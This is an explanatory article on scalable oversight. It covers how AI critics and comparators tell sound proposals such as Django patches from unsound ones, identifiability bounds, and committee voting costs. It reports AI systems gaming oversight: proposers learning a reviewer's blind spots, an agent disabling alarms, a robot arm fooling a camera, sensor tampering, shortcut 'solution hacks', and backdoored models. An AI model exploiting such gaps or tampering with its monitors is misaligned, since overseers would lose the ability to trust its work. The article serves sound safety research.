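# How critics tell sound AI proposals from unsound ones, and how they are fooled

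## What is a critic asked to do when an AI proposes an action?

AI systems increasingly suggest actions that somebody else has to approve, such as a change to a program, a step in a proof or a command on a live server. The system making the suggestion is the *proposer*. A *critic* is a model or person that examines one suggestion and accepts it, rejects it or points out its flaws. The critic has to tell *sound* actions, which are acceptable by the standard the overseer cares about, from unsound ones, often with less skill or information than the proposer. This problem is part of scalable oversight, the branch of AI safety research on supervising systems whose work people cannot fully check themselves. It also has roots in older computer science, especially the study of proofs that a weak checker can verify and boosting, a method for combining many weak predictors into a strong one.

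### One bug and eight patches

Software repair is a convenient example because tests settle most disputes about whether a fix is correct. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of 500 programming tasks, each with a real bug report or change request from the code-sharing site GitHub, the code as it stood at the time, and a set of tests hidden from whoever writes the fix. One task comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. The task is to change the format of the text produced by a function named escape(). A second function, urlize(), which turns web addresses into links, depends on the old format because it first undoes the escaping in that text. The Django developers changed both functions. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Probe to Generate* that a coding agent named Trae had changed only escape(), which leaves urlize() broken.

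Suppose a coding agent offers eight patches for this task, some like the developers' and some like Trae's. A reviewer can read the patches and the surrounding code but not the hidden tests, and must choose one patch or refuse all eight. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) set up this situation on all 500 tasks, with GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, as the proposer. A single attempt solved 67.0% of the tasks. At least one of eight attempts passed on 79.0%, and a selection procedure without access to the hidden tests returned a passing patch on 76.4%.

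In the procedure, critics reviewed each patch alone and answered yes or no, while *comparators* looked at two patches side by side and picked the better one. The hidden tests were the *verifier*, which checks a proposal against a stated standard. A verifier can be mechanical, as here, or a learned model. Reviewers usually have some weaker verifiers too, such as the tests already in the repository. A project maintainer who reads a patch and the arguments for and against it, then gives the final verdict, is the *judge*. One model can fill several of these roles. In a debate, two models argue against each other before the judge.

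Comparing two patches is a different task from judging one. A critic who sees only Trae's patch has to think of urlize() unprompted, while a comparator who also sees the developers' patch can notice that one of them edits a second function and only has to ask whether that edit was needed. Comparison also separates candidates that all look acceptable. On GSM-Plus, a set of school mathematics problems, Sunkaraneni and colleagues found that candidates tied for the critics' top score in 56% of cases at first and in 93% as the pool of answers grew, so the scores became less useful for choosing an answer. But a comparator always picks a winner. On the 21% of SWE-bench tasks where all eight patches failed the hidden tests, a comparator working alone would have sent forward a failing patch. Rejecting all eight requires a reviewer who is allowed to accept none of them.

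Whether an action is sound depends on when the reviewer judges it. In a task of many steps, an action is sound if it makes progress towards a correct result and leaves that result achievable. An edit to escape() alone is a sound first step, since the agent can still repair urlize() afterwards, but it is unsound as a finished patch because urlize() would remain broken.

### The four outcomes

A critic can accept or reject a proposal that is either sound or unsound, so there are four possible outcomes, two of them errors. *False acceptance* means approving an unsound proposal, and *false rejection* means refusing a sound one. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) counted all four outcomes on 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django. All 90 had passed the benchmark's own tests, but 55 were wrong according to a stricter set of tests, with some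 corrections by hand. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at its default effort setting, could read the code, run commands and write its own tests.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Sound patch (35) | 33 | 2 (false rejection) |
| Unsound patch (55) | 26 (false acceptance) | 29 |

This reviewer refused only 6% of the good patches but let through 47% of the bad ones. Two of the three authors work at Trust My Bot, which makes software that runs this kind of review before every code upload, so the result hardly serves their interest. The researchers deliberately collected many wrong patches, so the counts can't be used to estimate how often a patch that passes review in ordinary work is broken.

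A verifier has to decide which patches go in the bottom row, and it can make mistakes. *SWE-ABS* (2026), the source of the stricter tests, treats passing the benchmark's original tests as necessary but not sufficient for a patch to be correct. Trae's patch, for example, passes every original test because those tests check only the output of escape(). Li and colleagues made small, behaviour-changing edits to the developers' fixes across the benchmark and found that on 77% of the tasks, at least one altered version still passed every original test. When they added tests to close the gaps, the measured success rates of the ten leading repair agents fell by 4.2% to 9.0%.

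Passing the hidden tests may not even be necessary for a fix to be sound. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) looks for tests that demand more than the task description does, so that a reasonable correct fix would fail them. The stricter tests may have the same problem. Shen and colleagues had a model judge, for each of the 55 wrong patches, whether the original request really called for the behaviour that the failing test checks. The model answered with a clear yes for only 6 and a no for 32. Some of the 26 false acceptances may therefore have been correct decisions. Hidden tests are a useful proxy for soundness, and nearly every number about critics of code depends on them.

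### Why use a critic at all

The most obvious reason to use an AI critic is that people can't read all the code AI tools now produce. Shen and colleagues cite a study of 806 open-source projects in which the lines of code added rose by 281% in the first month after a project adopted the coding agent Cursor, though the gain faded after two months. In data from more than 10,000 developers, the time spent reviewing each proposed change rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. A review by Opus 5.5 at the default setting cost about nine cents.

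Critics are also promising because checking a proposal is often easier than producing one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes several forms of this gap. One is in memory, since recognising a name in a list is easier than recalling it. Another is in computation. For many problems, such as filling in a large Sudoku grid, a proposed solution can be checked quickly, but most computer scientists believe that finding one takes far longer, though nobody has proved it. If checking is also easier than producing for the work AI systems do, a critic can be weaker than the proposer and still be useful.

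Language models provide some evidence that checking is easier than solving, but it is weaker than it looks. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems step by step, with human annotations as the standard. On all but a few problems, every model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. But a checker that approved every step would score exactly the share of correct steps, so the comparison mainly shows that the models did better than blanket approval. Some tasks are also harder to check than to solve. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that this can happen when a problem has many correct answers, because the solver needs only one and may pick an easy one, while the checker must handle any answer, including one that is almost right. For example, it is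 easy to produce two graphs that differ in structure by giving them different numbers of edges, but deciding whether two arbitrary graphs differ in structure can take much more work. Code is somewhat similar, since a bug has many possible fixes and a wrong patch can closely resemble a right one.

Critics are also useful because the proposer may know more than the overseer. A coding agent may have spent an hour running the program and reading its files, while the maintainer sees only a twenty-line patch. A critic with time to explore the same code can learn some of what the agent learned and report it to the maintainer.

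People use critics in three settings, and the same mistake has different consequences in each. When a critic helps choose among several proposals, a false rejection does little harm as long as another sound proposal remains. When a critic approves or blocks single actions, as in a review before code goes into a product, a false rejection throws away good work and a false acceptance puts a bug in front of users. In training, the critic's verdict becomes the reward, which developers call reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when the critic is itself a model. Training makes the proposer more likely to repeat whatever earned approval, so an error affects later proposals as well.

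### Informed oversight

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, called an early form of the difficulty with rewards "informed oversight". He argued that the difficulty can remain even when the overseer is smarter than the agent.

Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, describes an agent A that produces an output y with true worth U(y), and an overseer B that gives a reward B(y) based on its estimate of that worth. If the agent cannot foresee any error in the estimate, it expects to get the most reward by doing the most good, so its incentives are right. The overseer's general intelligence does not guarantee this, because the agent may have had particular thoughts while producing y that the overseer never had, and these can reveal where B(y) differs from U(y).

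Suppose an agent solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions but hands in only part of the grid. It deserves a reward if that part belongs to some complete solution. The overseer is better at Sudoku and can find solutions of its own, but most of them do not match the agent's fragment, so it cannot tell whether the fragment is correct. Similarly, an overseer that wants pictures of cats without hidden messages, but cannot detect such messages, must give a clean picture the same reward as a tampered one.

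These cases differ in whether the agent can easily show that its proposal is sound. In the Sudoku case, it can show the whole grid, which the overseer can check in a moment. A comment under the Arbital entry points out that for the picture there is no short proof of innocence, only a short proof of guilt. Trae's patch is more like the picture, because a single wrong web address shows that a change to escape() is harmful, but no brief argument shows that the change is harmless everywhere in a large code base. Overseers therefore need a way to bring out the arguments against a proposal, which the proposer has little reason to volunteer.

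One remedy is to let the overseer see the agent's reasoning as well as its output. This works only if the overseer understands how the agent thinks, which Arbital describes as a serious requirement. A stricter remedy is to refuse any action whose rationale the overseer cannot follow. This is safer, but it rules out every action that works for reasons that are hard to discover, and such actions may account for much of a capable system's value. The rule also has no clear boundary, because nearly any action has some consequences that the overseer understands and others that it does not.

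### Three ways to be fooled

A critic may approve an unsound patch because it lacks the evidence, misreads the evidence, or faces a proposer that has learned what the critic misses, and each of these causes needs a different fix.

A critic lacks evidence when everything it can observe looks the same for a sound and an unsound proposal. A reviewer who sees only the results of Django's original tests cannot distinguish Trae's patch from the developers' patch, however careful the review, because the results are identical. The reviewer needs a new observation, such as a test that runs escape() and urlize() together.

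Misreading is a failure to use available evidence. Shen and colleagues' data contain a fairly clear example, because the same model reviewed the same patches, with the same files and tools, at several effort settings. At high effort, Opus 5.5 rejected 13 unsound patches that it had accepted at low effort, and it switched the other way only once. The evidence for rejecting those 13 was therefore available at low effort too. Some of the low-effort approvals had no recorded reasoning. It is harder to tell why Opus still accepted 25 unsound patches at high effort. It may have overlooked the flaw, its tools may not have revealed the flaw, or the label may be wrong.

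The remaining case arises only when the proposer adapts to the critic. Nobody trained the coding agents in these experiments to get past the reviewer, so the error rates reflect ordinary mistakes. Training a proposer against a critic changes which mistakes it makes. A reviewer might catch 98 of every 100 flawed patches but never check functions downstream of the edited one. If the proposer is rewarded for approval, it will produce more patches with downstream faults, because those get approved, and the 98% figure will become a poor guide to what the reviewer will catch. Researchers call this judge hacking, and it requires no intention to deceive. An agent that guards a computer network, and is rewarded whenever the owner sees no sign of an attack, can earn that reward by stopping attacks or by disabling the alarms.

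## When can a sound action be told from an unsound one at all?

*Identifiability* means that the available evidence differs enough between sound and unsound proposals for some procedure to separate them. The results of Django's original tests do not meet this condition for Trae's patch. *Coverage* is a different property, the chance that at least one of the proposals is sound. Eight patches for one bug may well include a sound one even if the reviewer has no way to find it. Sunkaraneni and colleagues worked out the mathematics of both alongside their SWE-bench experiment.

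### States, actions and progress

Their model treats work on a task as a series of *states*. A state is the current partial solution, such as the Django code with some edits made. An action turns one state into another. A state is *valid* if the work can still be finished correctly from it. Each valid state has a *rank*, a whole number that is zero when the work is finished and correct and at least one before then. An action is *progressing-sound* if it leads to a valid state of lower rank. Since each such action lowers the rank by at least one, and the rank can't go below zero, a series of progressing-sound actions that starts at rank L must reach a correct result within L steps.

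For the Django task, the rank could be the number of functions that still need repair. The code starts at rank 2, a correct edit to escape() brings it to 1, and a correct edit to urlize() brings it to 0. Adding a comment does no harm but leaves the rank at 2, so it does not count as progress. Submitting the patch at rank 1 leads to an invalid state.

Local identifiability then consists of three conditions, which must hold at every valid, unfinished state that the work can reach:

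1. The critic never rejects a sound action.
2. The critic rejects an unsound action with probability at least β, where β is above zero.
3. The comparator, shown one sound and one unsound action, picks the sound one with probability at least 1/2 + σ, where σ is above zero.

The critic and the comparator must also be efficient, meaning their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The same β and σ must hold at every state, but both can be small, since repeated votes can strengthen a weak signal. Few real critics meet the first condition. Sunkaraneni and colleagues relax it in an extension where the critic rejects a sound action with probability at most γ.

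### Plenty of sound proposals and no way to choose

Drawing more proposals raises coverage but does not necessarily make the sound ones easier to recognise. Proposition 1 of the same paper gives a counterexample. There are M possible actions, numbered 1 to M, and all but one are sound. Call the number of the unsound action θ. The proposer picks an action uniformly at random, whatever the value of θ. The selector has all of this information except the value of θ, and it can draw any number of extra proposals.

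A critic judging action 3 must reject it with probability at least β if θ is 3, and must never reject it otherwise. But everything the critic can observe has the same distribution in both cases, so it rejects action 3 with the same probability in both. That probability must be zero because the critic never rejects action 3 when it is sound, so β cannot be positive.

The proof for a comparator is similar. When it is shown actions 3 and 5, it has to pick action 5 with probability at least 1/2 + σ if θ is 3, and action 3 with probability at least 1/2 + σ if θ is 5. Its behaviour is again the same in both cases, so the two probabilities add up to at most 1. To meet the condition, they must add up to at least 1 + 2σ, which is impossible if σ is above zero. Extra proposals don't help, because they look the same for every θ.

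This result is about worst-case guarantees, so it does not rule out a high success rate. In the same task, a selector that accepts the first proposal without checking it succeeds with probability 1 − 1/M, or 99.9% of the time when M is 1,000. Whether that is good enough depends on what the bad action does. Most people would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of a badly formatted link, but perhaps not the same chance of deleting a customer database.

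Proposals can still carry information about their own quality. Proposition 1 assumes a proposer whose output has nothing to do with θ, but a real proposer often gives the right answer more frequently than any particular wrong one, so agreement among its answers is evidence that they are right. On GSM-Plus, a single answer from a small model was right 49.1% of the time, while the most common of eight answers was right 66.9% of the time. Agreement is much weaker evidence for code. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues picked whichever of GPT-5.4 nano's eight patches most resembled the others, the patch passed on 70.0% of tasks, against 68.4% for a random pick.

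The selector doesn't have to find out what θ is, either. *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (2026) proves in general that if one action is best under every possibility consistent with the evidence, the selector can take that action without knowing which possibility is true. It also proves that if there is no such action, no rule that uses only this evidence is best under all of those possibilities. In the task with M actions, no action is sound for every θ. A single observation showing that action 3 is sound would solve the problem, even though M − 1 values of θ would still be possible.

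### How much the evidence has to differ

Proposition 1 covers the extreme case in which the evidence is identical for sound and unsound actions. In practice the evidence usually differs a little, which can give a critic only a limited edge. Sunkaraneni and colleagues do not state a bound on this edge, but one follows from their definitions by a short derivation.

The *total variation distance*, T, measures how much the evidence differs between two situations. It is the largest gap between an observable event's probability in one situation and its probability in the other. If the only evidence is an automatic code checker's warning, which appears for 30% of unsound patches and 10% of sound ones, then T is 0.2. T is 0 when all evidence is equally likely in both situations, and 1 when the evidence always shows which situation holds.

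Suppose a comparator sees two patches. In world A the first is sound and the second is not, and in world B it is the other way round. Let p(A) and p(B) be its chances of picking the first patch in each world. An edge of σ requires p(A) to be at least 1/2 + σ and p(B) to be at most 1/2 − σ, so the two must differ by at least 2σ. But the comparator's choice depends only on the evidence, plus perhaps some coin flips that have nothing to do with the patches. Its probability therefore cannot differ between the worlds by more than T. Hence

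σ ≤ T/2.

For a critic, one world has a sound patch and the other an unsound one. The critic rejects with probability at most γ in the first world and at least β in the second, so by the same reasoning

β − γ ≤ T.

T has to cover everything available to the critic or comparator, so it may be larger for a pair of patches than for one patch.

Both inequalities have published equivalents. *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* proves that a selector's average accuracy over two worlds is at most (1 + T)/2, which is the comparator bound in another form. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, state that the false rejection and false acceptance rates add up to at least 1 − T. If T is 0.2, at least one of those rates is 40% or higher.

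The limit applies to a whole review procedure as well as to a single verdict, so it also covers a hundred critics who read the same file and then vote. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that no chain of verifiers that all use the same evidence can beat the best possible decision based on that evidence. Repetition can average out a critic's random lapses, but it does not change T.

The inequality can also be used to estimate a lower bound on T from a critic's measured performance. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, Opus 5.5 rejected 53% of the unsound patches and 6% of the sound ones. If the labels are right, the evidence available to it therefore had a T of roughly 0.47 or more on those patches. A poor result doesn't show that T is low, since the critic may have had good evidence and not used it.

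### What supplies the evidence

The simplest way to tell a sound action from an unsound one is to use a verifier that tests individual actions, such as a type checker or a test suite. If it accepts every sound action and misses an unsound one with probability at most ν, it has an edge of β = 1 − ν as a critic. It can also serve as a comparator between a sound and an unsound candidate. If it rejects exactly one, the comparator picks the other, and otherwise it tosses a coin. When the verifier rejects the unsound candidate with probability p, this method picks the sound one with probability p + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2 + p/2. Since p is at least 1 − ν, the comparator edge is σ = (1 − ν)/2. This is Corollary 1 in Sunkaraneni and colleagues' paper. A test suite that catches only one bad patch in five has a β of 0.2 and a σ of 0.1, and both satisfy the theory.

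These values also match the two-world bound exactly, so no other use of the same verdicts could do better. A verifier that misses unsound actions with probability ν produces different evidence in the two worlds only when it catches an unsound action, so T is 1 − ν. The corollary assumes that the verifier never rejects sound work, which is false for tests that require more than the task description does.

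A good enough verifier makes learned critics unnecessary. In Blocksworld, a planning task about stacking blocks, a simple program can check whether a plan works. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B generated five plans for each problem. The first plan worked on 59.5% of problems, and choosing one that passed the check raised this to 99.0%. A committee of critics and comparators also reached 99.0%, but it processed more than six times as much text.

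When a reviewer can run only a few checks, the choice of checks matters. *Best-of-Evidence* (2026) analyses a pool of K candidates that differ in a set of yes-or-no features, with one candidate for every combination and only one of them correct. A reviewer who tests whole candidates finds the correct one with probability (q + 1)/K after q tests, counting a final guess. A reviewer who tests one feature at a time needs only log₂ K tests to be certain. For 1,024 candidates, ten feature tests always find the correct one, while ten candidate tests find it about 1% of the time. Real patches don't divide so neatly, but checking whether urlize() still expects the old format would sort all eight Django patches at once, while reading one patch line by line would help with only that patch.

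Tests that a proposer writes for itself are doubtful evidence that its proposal is sound. Guo and colleagues had language models write programs to play Atari video games, along with the tests used to evaluate those programs, over ten rounds of revision. Six of the seven models ended with a Pong program that scored −21.0, slightly worse than random play, although their own tests rated the programs between 0.83 and 1.00 out of 1. The researchers then added a hidden check that compared each new program with the previous one and showed the model only whether the change was accepted. With this check, GPT-5.5's average score on Breakout rose from 7.4 to 15.2. With an otherwise similar check based on the model's own tests, the score was 7.2, which suggests that the outside evidence caused the improvement. The results are noisy, with three runs per condition, and for MiniMax-M2.7 the check based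 on self-written tests did almost as well as the hidden one.

### Adding information without changing the patches

The most direct way to test whether a selector can identify sound proposals is to hold the proposals fixed and change only what the selector can see. Sunkaraneni and colleagues did this with eight patches per SWE-bench task, all written by Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model that also compared them. At least one of the eight was correct on 79.2% of the tasks. In one condition, the model saw the bug description and two patches. In the other, it could also consult the repository, meaning the rest of the project's code. In a case like Trae's patch, a reviewer would learn from the repository why urlize() depends on escape().

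With repository access, the comparator's accuracy on the pairs it decided rose from 56% to 63%. It called about a third of pairs ties with or without access. If each tie counts as half a success, the edge σ rose from 0.04 to 0.09, and the share of tasks solved rose from 67.0% to 69.6%. *Oracle-gap recovery*, the share of a perfect selector's gain that the real selector achieves, rose from 24% to 40%.

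The gain was 13 solved tasks out of 500, which is real but not large, and each judgement took longer. The recovery figures are also less reliable than they look. They imply that a random patch from this set passes about 63% of the time, but elsewhere the paper reports 66.4% for the same model's patches. With the higher figure, recovery would be about 5% without the repository and 25% with it. The paper also reports elsewhere that comparators choosing among this model's patches solved 72.3% of tasks, more than the comparator with repository access solved here. The direction of the effect fits the theory, but its size depends on details of the set-up.

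The same paper reports the edges of several judges on other tasks:

| Task and judge | Unsound rejected (β) | Sound rejected (γ) | Comparator edge (σ) | Oracle-gap recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 85% |
| GSM-Plus, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 77% |
| Programming contests, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 46% |
| SWE-bench critic, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.04 | 0.06 | – | – |
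| SWE-bench comparator, patches only | – | – | 0.04 | 24% |
| SWE-bench comparator, with repository | – | – | 0.09 | 40% |

A very small model judged mathematics well, while a model about sixteen times its size was nearly useless at judging patches one at a time, accepting 94% of the correct patches and 96% of the incorrect ones. The proposers and tasks differ from row to row, so the table can't isolate a cause. One plausible reason is that a worked solution to a mathematics problem contains most of what a reader needs to check it, whereas a patch often fails because of code it doesn't touch.

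### Checking a finished answer and checking a step

Proposition 2 in Sunkaraneni and colleagues' paper shows that a reliable test of finished work isn't enough to judge the steps along the way. It uses a classic problem called circuit satisfiability. A circuit takes on-or-off inputs and produces a single on-or-off output, and the problem is to find inputs that turn the output on. As with a large Sudoku grid, a complete set of inputs is easy to check but can be very hard to find. The problem is *NP-complete*, which means that a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for many other problems that researchers believe have none.

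Suppose a proposer fixes a circuit's inputs one at a time. A step is sound if some choice of the remaining inputs still turns the output on. Given any circuit ψ, we can build a larger circuit C with one extra input x, so that C's output is on exactly when x is on or ψ's output is on. At the start, a correct finish is reachable because x can be on. But if the proposer first switches x off, that step is sound only if some choice of inputs satisfies ψ. Judging this step is therefore as hard as deciding whether ψ can be satisfied.

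An efficient critic would overcome this difficulty even if it rejected unsound steps with only a modest probability β, provided it never rejected a sound one. One could run it about 1.1/β times and conclude that ψ has no solution if it rejected even once. This would be a fast randomised test for unsatisfiable circuits, which complexity theorists generally believe does not exist. The result concerns a single critic that must work for every circuit, so it does not rule out critics that do well on the steps people meet in practice.

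The obstacle here is limited time, whereas in Proposition 1 it was missing information. The critic can see the whole circuit, so with unlimited time it could always give the right verdict. In the two-world bound, T would be 1, but the bound is a ceiling on what any reader of the evidence can achieve, and a critic with limited time may fall far below it.

If its step is sound, the proposer can sometimes remove the obstacle by giving the critic a complete set of inputs that works, just as the agent in the Sudoku example can show the whole grid. The critic can check these inputs quickly. But a proposer that has not yet worked out the rest of the solution cannot do this. A coding agent halfway through a repair is often in that position, and the hidden tests can only check the patch it eventually submits.

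### Right answers from wrong methods

Sometimes a result looks the same whether or not the work behind it was sound. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied this in science and mathematics problems. They define a "solution hack" as a correct answer that the model reached by replacing an essential step of reasoning with a shortcut, such as guessing a formula or extending a pattern from a few cases. A grader who sees only the final answer has a T of zero for telling a hacked solution from a properly derived one, since both answers are correct.

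The written solution provides more evidence. Experts labeled 300 solutions, and the researchers used the labels to develop an automatic judge, a panel of three language models that reads each solution without seeing the reference answer. The panel caught 61% of expert-confirmed hacks and wrongly flagged 17% of clean solutions, so β − γ was about 0.44. It flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems, and 37.4% of those to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. Among answers credited as correct, the flagged share was highest for GPT-4.1, at 44.1%, and lowest for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, at 8.2%.

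Ren and colleagues call these rates lower bounds because the panel's missed hacks outnumber its false alarms. That was true of the labelled solutions, about 35% of which were hacks. But with the same error rates, false alarms would outnumber misses wherever fewer than about 30% of solutions were hacks, and the panel flagged a smaller share than that for several models. The low rate on textbook problems suggests that the panel raises fewer false alarms on easy work, so the error for any one model is hard to know.

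Whether these solutions are unsound depends on what the overseer cares about. In one problem, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It estimated their size from the sixth root, tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality, and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because a numerical search replaced the intended number theory. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so a matching product proves the answer is right. An overseer who only wanted the primes should accept the solution, but one who wanted to know whether the model can do number theory should not.

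The distinction matters more when the overseer will rely on the method again. A formula guessed from three cases may work for the current question and fail on the next. In a separate experiment, the researchers told models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to decline to answer. Under the strictest instruction, the share of hacked solutions fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and reported accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of correct answers without a hack fell only slightly, from 34.7% to 31.3%. The models mostly declined the questions they had been answering by shortcut, which suggests they had no proper solution to offer.

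All of this relies on models writing down what they actually did. If a model searched for the answer and then wrote up a tidy derivation, the panel would lose much of its evidence, and overseers would have to examine the model's internals.

### When the observations are the same

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that looks for safety methods with guarantees even in the worst case, have studied a more dangerous version of this problem. In the talk *Heuristic Arguments*, Neyman (2023) recalled a robot arm that OpenAI had tried to train to grasp a ball. The arm learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. A second camera at another angle would expose this trick, but Neyman worried that a sufficiently capable system could learn to exploit whatever gaps remained in the oversight. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection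 and ELK* gives a similar example, in which a model predicts what the security cameras around a diamond in a vault will show over the next hour. The predicted picture is the same whether the diamond stays in place or somebody tampers with the cameras.

ARC proposes looking for evidence in the model's internal computation. On ordinary inputs, the model predicts a picture of a diamond because there is a diamond. If it predicts the same picture because of tampering, a different part of its computation should be responsible. An overseer could collect cases where everything is known to be in order, find out what explains the model's output in those cases, and flag any new case that the explanation does not cover.

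Two mechanisms can differ without any fast way to tell them apart. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explores this with an old test for prime numbers. The Fermat test picks a random number a smaller than n, raises it to the power n, and passes n if the remainder after division by n is a again. Every prime passes, and most other numbers soon fail. But a few non-primes, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each of its prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560.

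Suppose someone knows primes only as "numbers that pass the Fermat test" and asks an AI system to find a large one with some further property. If that property is rare among primes and common among other numbers, the search may return a Carmichael number. In the analogy, primes are real diamonds, passing the test is a good camera picture, and Carmichael numbers are successful tampering. A system that plans by searching for actions with good predicted pictures might find tampering in the same way, with nothing in its predictions to distinguish it from a real diamond.

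Better primality tests exist. The Rabin–Miller test also looks for square roots of 1. Modulo a prime, the only ones are 1 and −1, but 67² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, which proves that 561 is not prime. The evidence was available to anyone who knew what to compute, but ARC worries about how anyone would find that computation. Mathematicians had the Fermat test for centuries before the stronger tests appeared in the 1970s, and nobody knows an automatic way to derive a stronger test from it. Training might produce a model that has learned only the equivalent of the Fermat test.

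The post's author knew of no clear example of two distinct mechanisms that no efficient procedure can separate. The author considered this only weak evidence that distinct mechanisms can always be separated efficiently, because the claim is so broad and "distinct mechanism" still lacks a precise definition. The author guessed that there was a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering with sensors. If the claim is false, interpretability research, which studies how models compute their outputs, would not solve the problem. Knowing how a model works does not help an overseer recognise tampering if every method of recognising it takes too long to run.

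The experimental evidence so far comes from simpler cases. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tests a detector on models with *backdoors*, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. An image model with a backdoor may answer "airplane" because the image shows an airplane or because it has a checkerboard pattern in the corner. The detector makes many small random changes to the model's parameters and records how the model's error on each input changes. If the error on a new input rises and falls with the errors on a set of trusted inputs, the model is probably processing them in the same way. For language models, the detector scored at least 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. This included models that attackers had modified to evade methods based on internal activations.

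Keenan and colleagues used planted backdoors because researchers cannot easily obtain models that deceive people of their own accord. By their account, the method works because a backdoor must not disturb normal performance, so it ends up in parts of the model that trusted inputs hardly use. Tampering that grew out of the same planning ability as honest work might leave no such trace. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is still working on the theory. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Michael Winer described the plan in June 2026, which is to detect structure in a model as training adds it and use that structure to estimate how the model will behave. *ARC's research agenda* explains that these estimates should be made without running the model, and at least as efficiently as by running it on sample inputs.

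If distinct mechanisms are indistinguishable, the earlier ARC post suggests fallbacks. One is to make tampering harder than doing the task, by using many redundant sensors and having people try to defeat them. The overseers would only have to decide whether a record might result from tampering, and they could refuse anything suspicious. Another is to make sensors so robust that nobody could fool them by accident. A system that fooled them would then have to be doing so deliberately, and might therefore contain the information needed to recognise tampering. The author was not comfortable relying on either fallback. A system that proposes tampering may not be able to tell it from honest work, and a sensor reading is just a database entry, which a system that had taken control could rewrite.

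## How does a weak signal become a reliable choice, and what does it cost?

Even when the evidence separates sound proposals from unsound ones, it often does so only weakly. A comparator that picks the sound patch 60% of the time isn't much use if we call it once, but the majority answer from several hundred calls will almost never be wrong, as long as the answers are independent. Sunkaraneni and colleagues built a *committee procedure* on this idea and proved an upper limit on how often it picks an unsound action. Their formula also gives the number of calls needed for a chosen level of reliability.

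### The committee procedure

At each step of a task, the procedure works as follows:

1. The proposer suggests k actions.
2. The critic examines each action m times. A single rejection removes the action.
3. The comparator votes r times on every pair of surviving actions, and the action with more votes wins the pair. The number r is odd, so there are no ties.
4. The action that wins the most pairs, known in voting theory as the *Copeland winner*, goes ahead.

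If no action survives the critic, the procedure fails. Otherwise it repeats these steps until the work is finished.

Choosing the patch with the most pairwise wins gives a sound patch as long as every sound patch beats every unsound one. The comparator doesn't need a reliable preference between two sound patches, or between two unsound ones. Suppose U unsound patches and at least one sound patch survive the critic. Each sound patch beats all the unsound ones, so it has at least U wins. Each unsound patch loses to all the sound ones, so it can beat at most the other U − 1 unsound patches.

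### How the error shrinks

If the pool contains a sound patch and the critic never rejects sound work, the procedure can fail only when an unsound patch passes the critic and then beats a sound one.

Each critic call rejects the unsound patch with probability at least β. If the calls are independent, the patch passes all m of them with probability at most (1 − β)^m.

Each comparator vote favours the sound patch with probability at least 1/2 + σ. The sound patch loses only if its share of the votes falls at least σ below the expected share. If the r votes are independent, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of this to at most e^(−2rσ²).

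Both things must happen for the pair to cause an error, so we multiply the two probabilities. There are at most k² pairs of a sound and an unsound patch, and the chance that any of them causes an error is no more than the sum of their separate chances. The selection error is therefore at most

k²(1 − β)^m e^(−2rσ²).

The total error at one step also includes the chance that none of the k proposals was sound. If each proposal is sound with probability at least α, independently of the others, that chance is at most (1 − α)^k.

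The bound is looser than necessary in two ways. For eight patches, the formula counts 64 pairs, but at most 16 can match a sound patch with an unsound one, which happens when there are four of each. The proof also requires every sound patch to beat every unsound one, although a sound patch can often win without that. However, the bound assumes independence, which makes it too optimistic because repeated calls to one model often share the same mistake.

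### What the guarantee costs

Suppose there are eight proposals and we want a selection error of at most 0.01. Without a critic, 64e^(−2rσ²) must be at most 0.01, so r must be at least ln(6,400)/(2σ²), or about 4.38/σ². Eight proposals form 28 pairs, so the total is 28r calls. The table also shows the results for a critic that has a β of 0.3 and never rejects sound work.

| Comparator edge σ | Critic calls per patch | Votes per pair | Calls in total |
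|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 439 | 12,292 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 1,753 | 49,084 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 261 | 7,388 |
| no comparator | 25 | 0 | 200 |

The number of votes needed grows as 1/σ², so halving the edge means about four times as many votes for the same guarantee. When repository access raised the comparator's edge from 0.04 to 0.09, the votes needed per pair at this error level fell from 2,739 to 541. Each vote with access could therefore cost about five times as much before the total exceeded the cost of voting without it.

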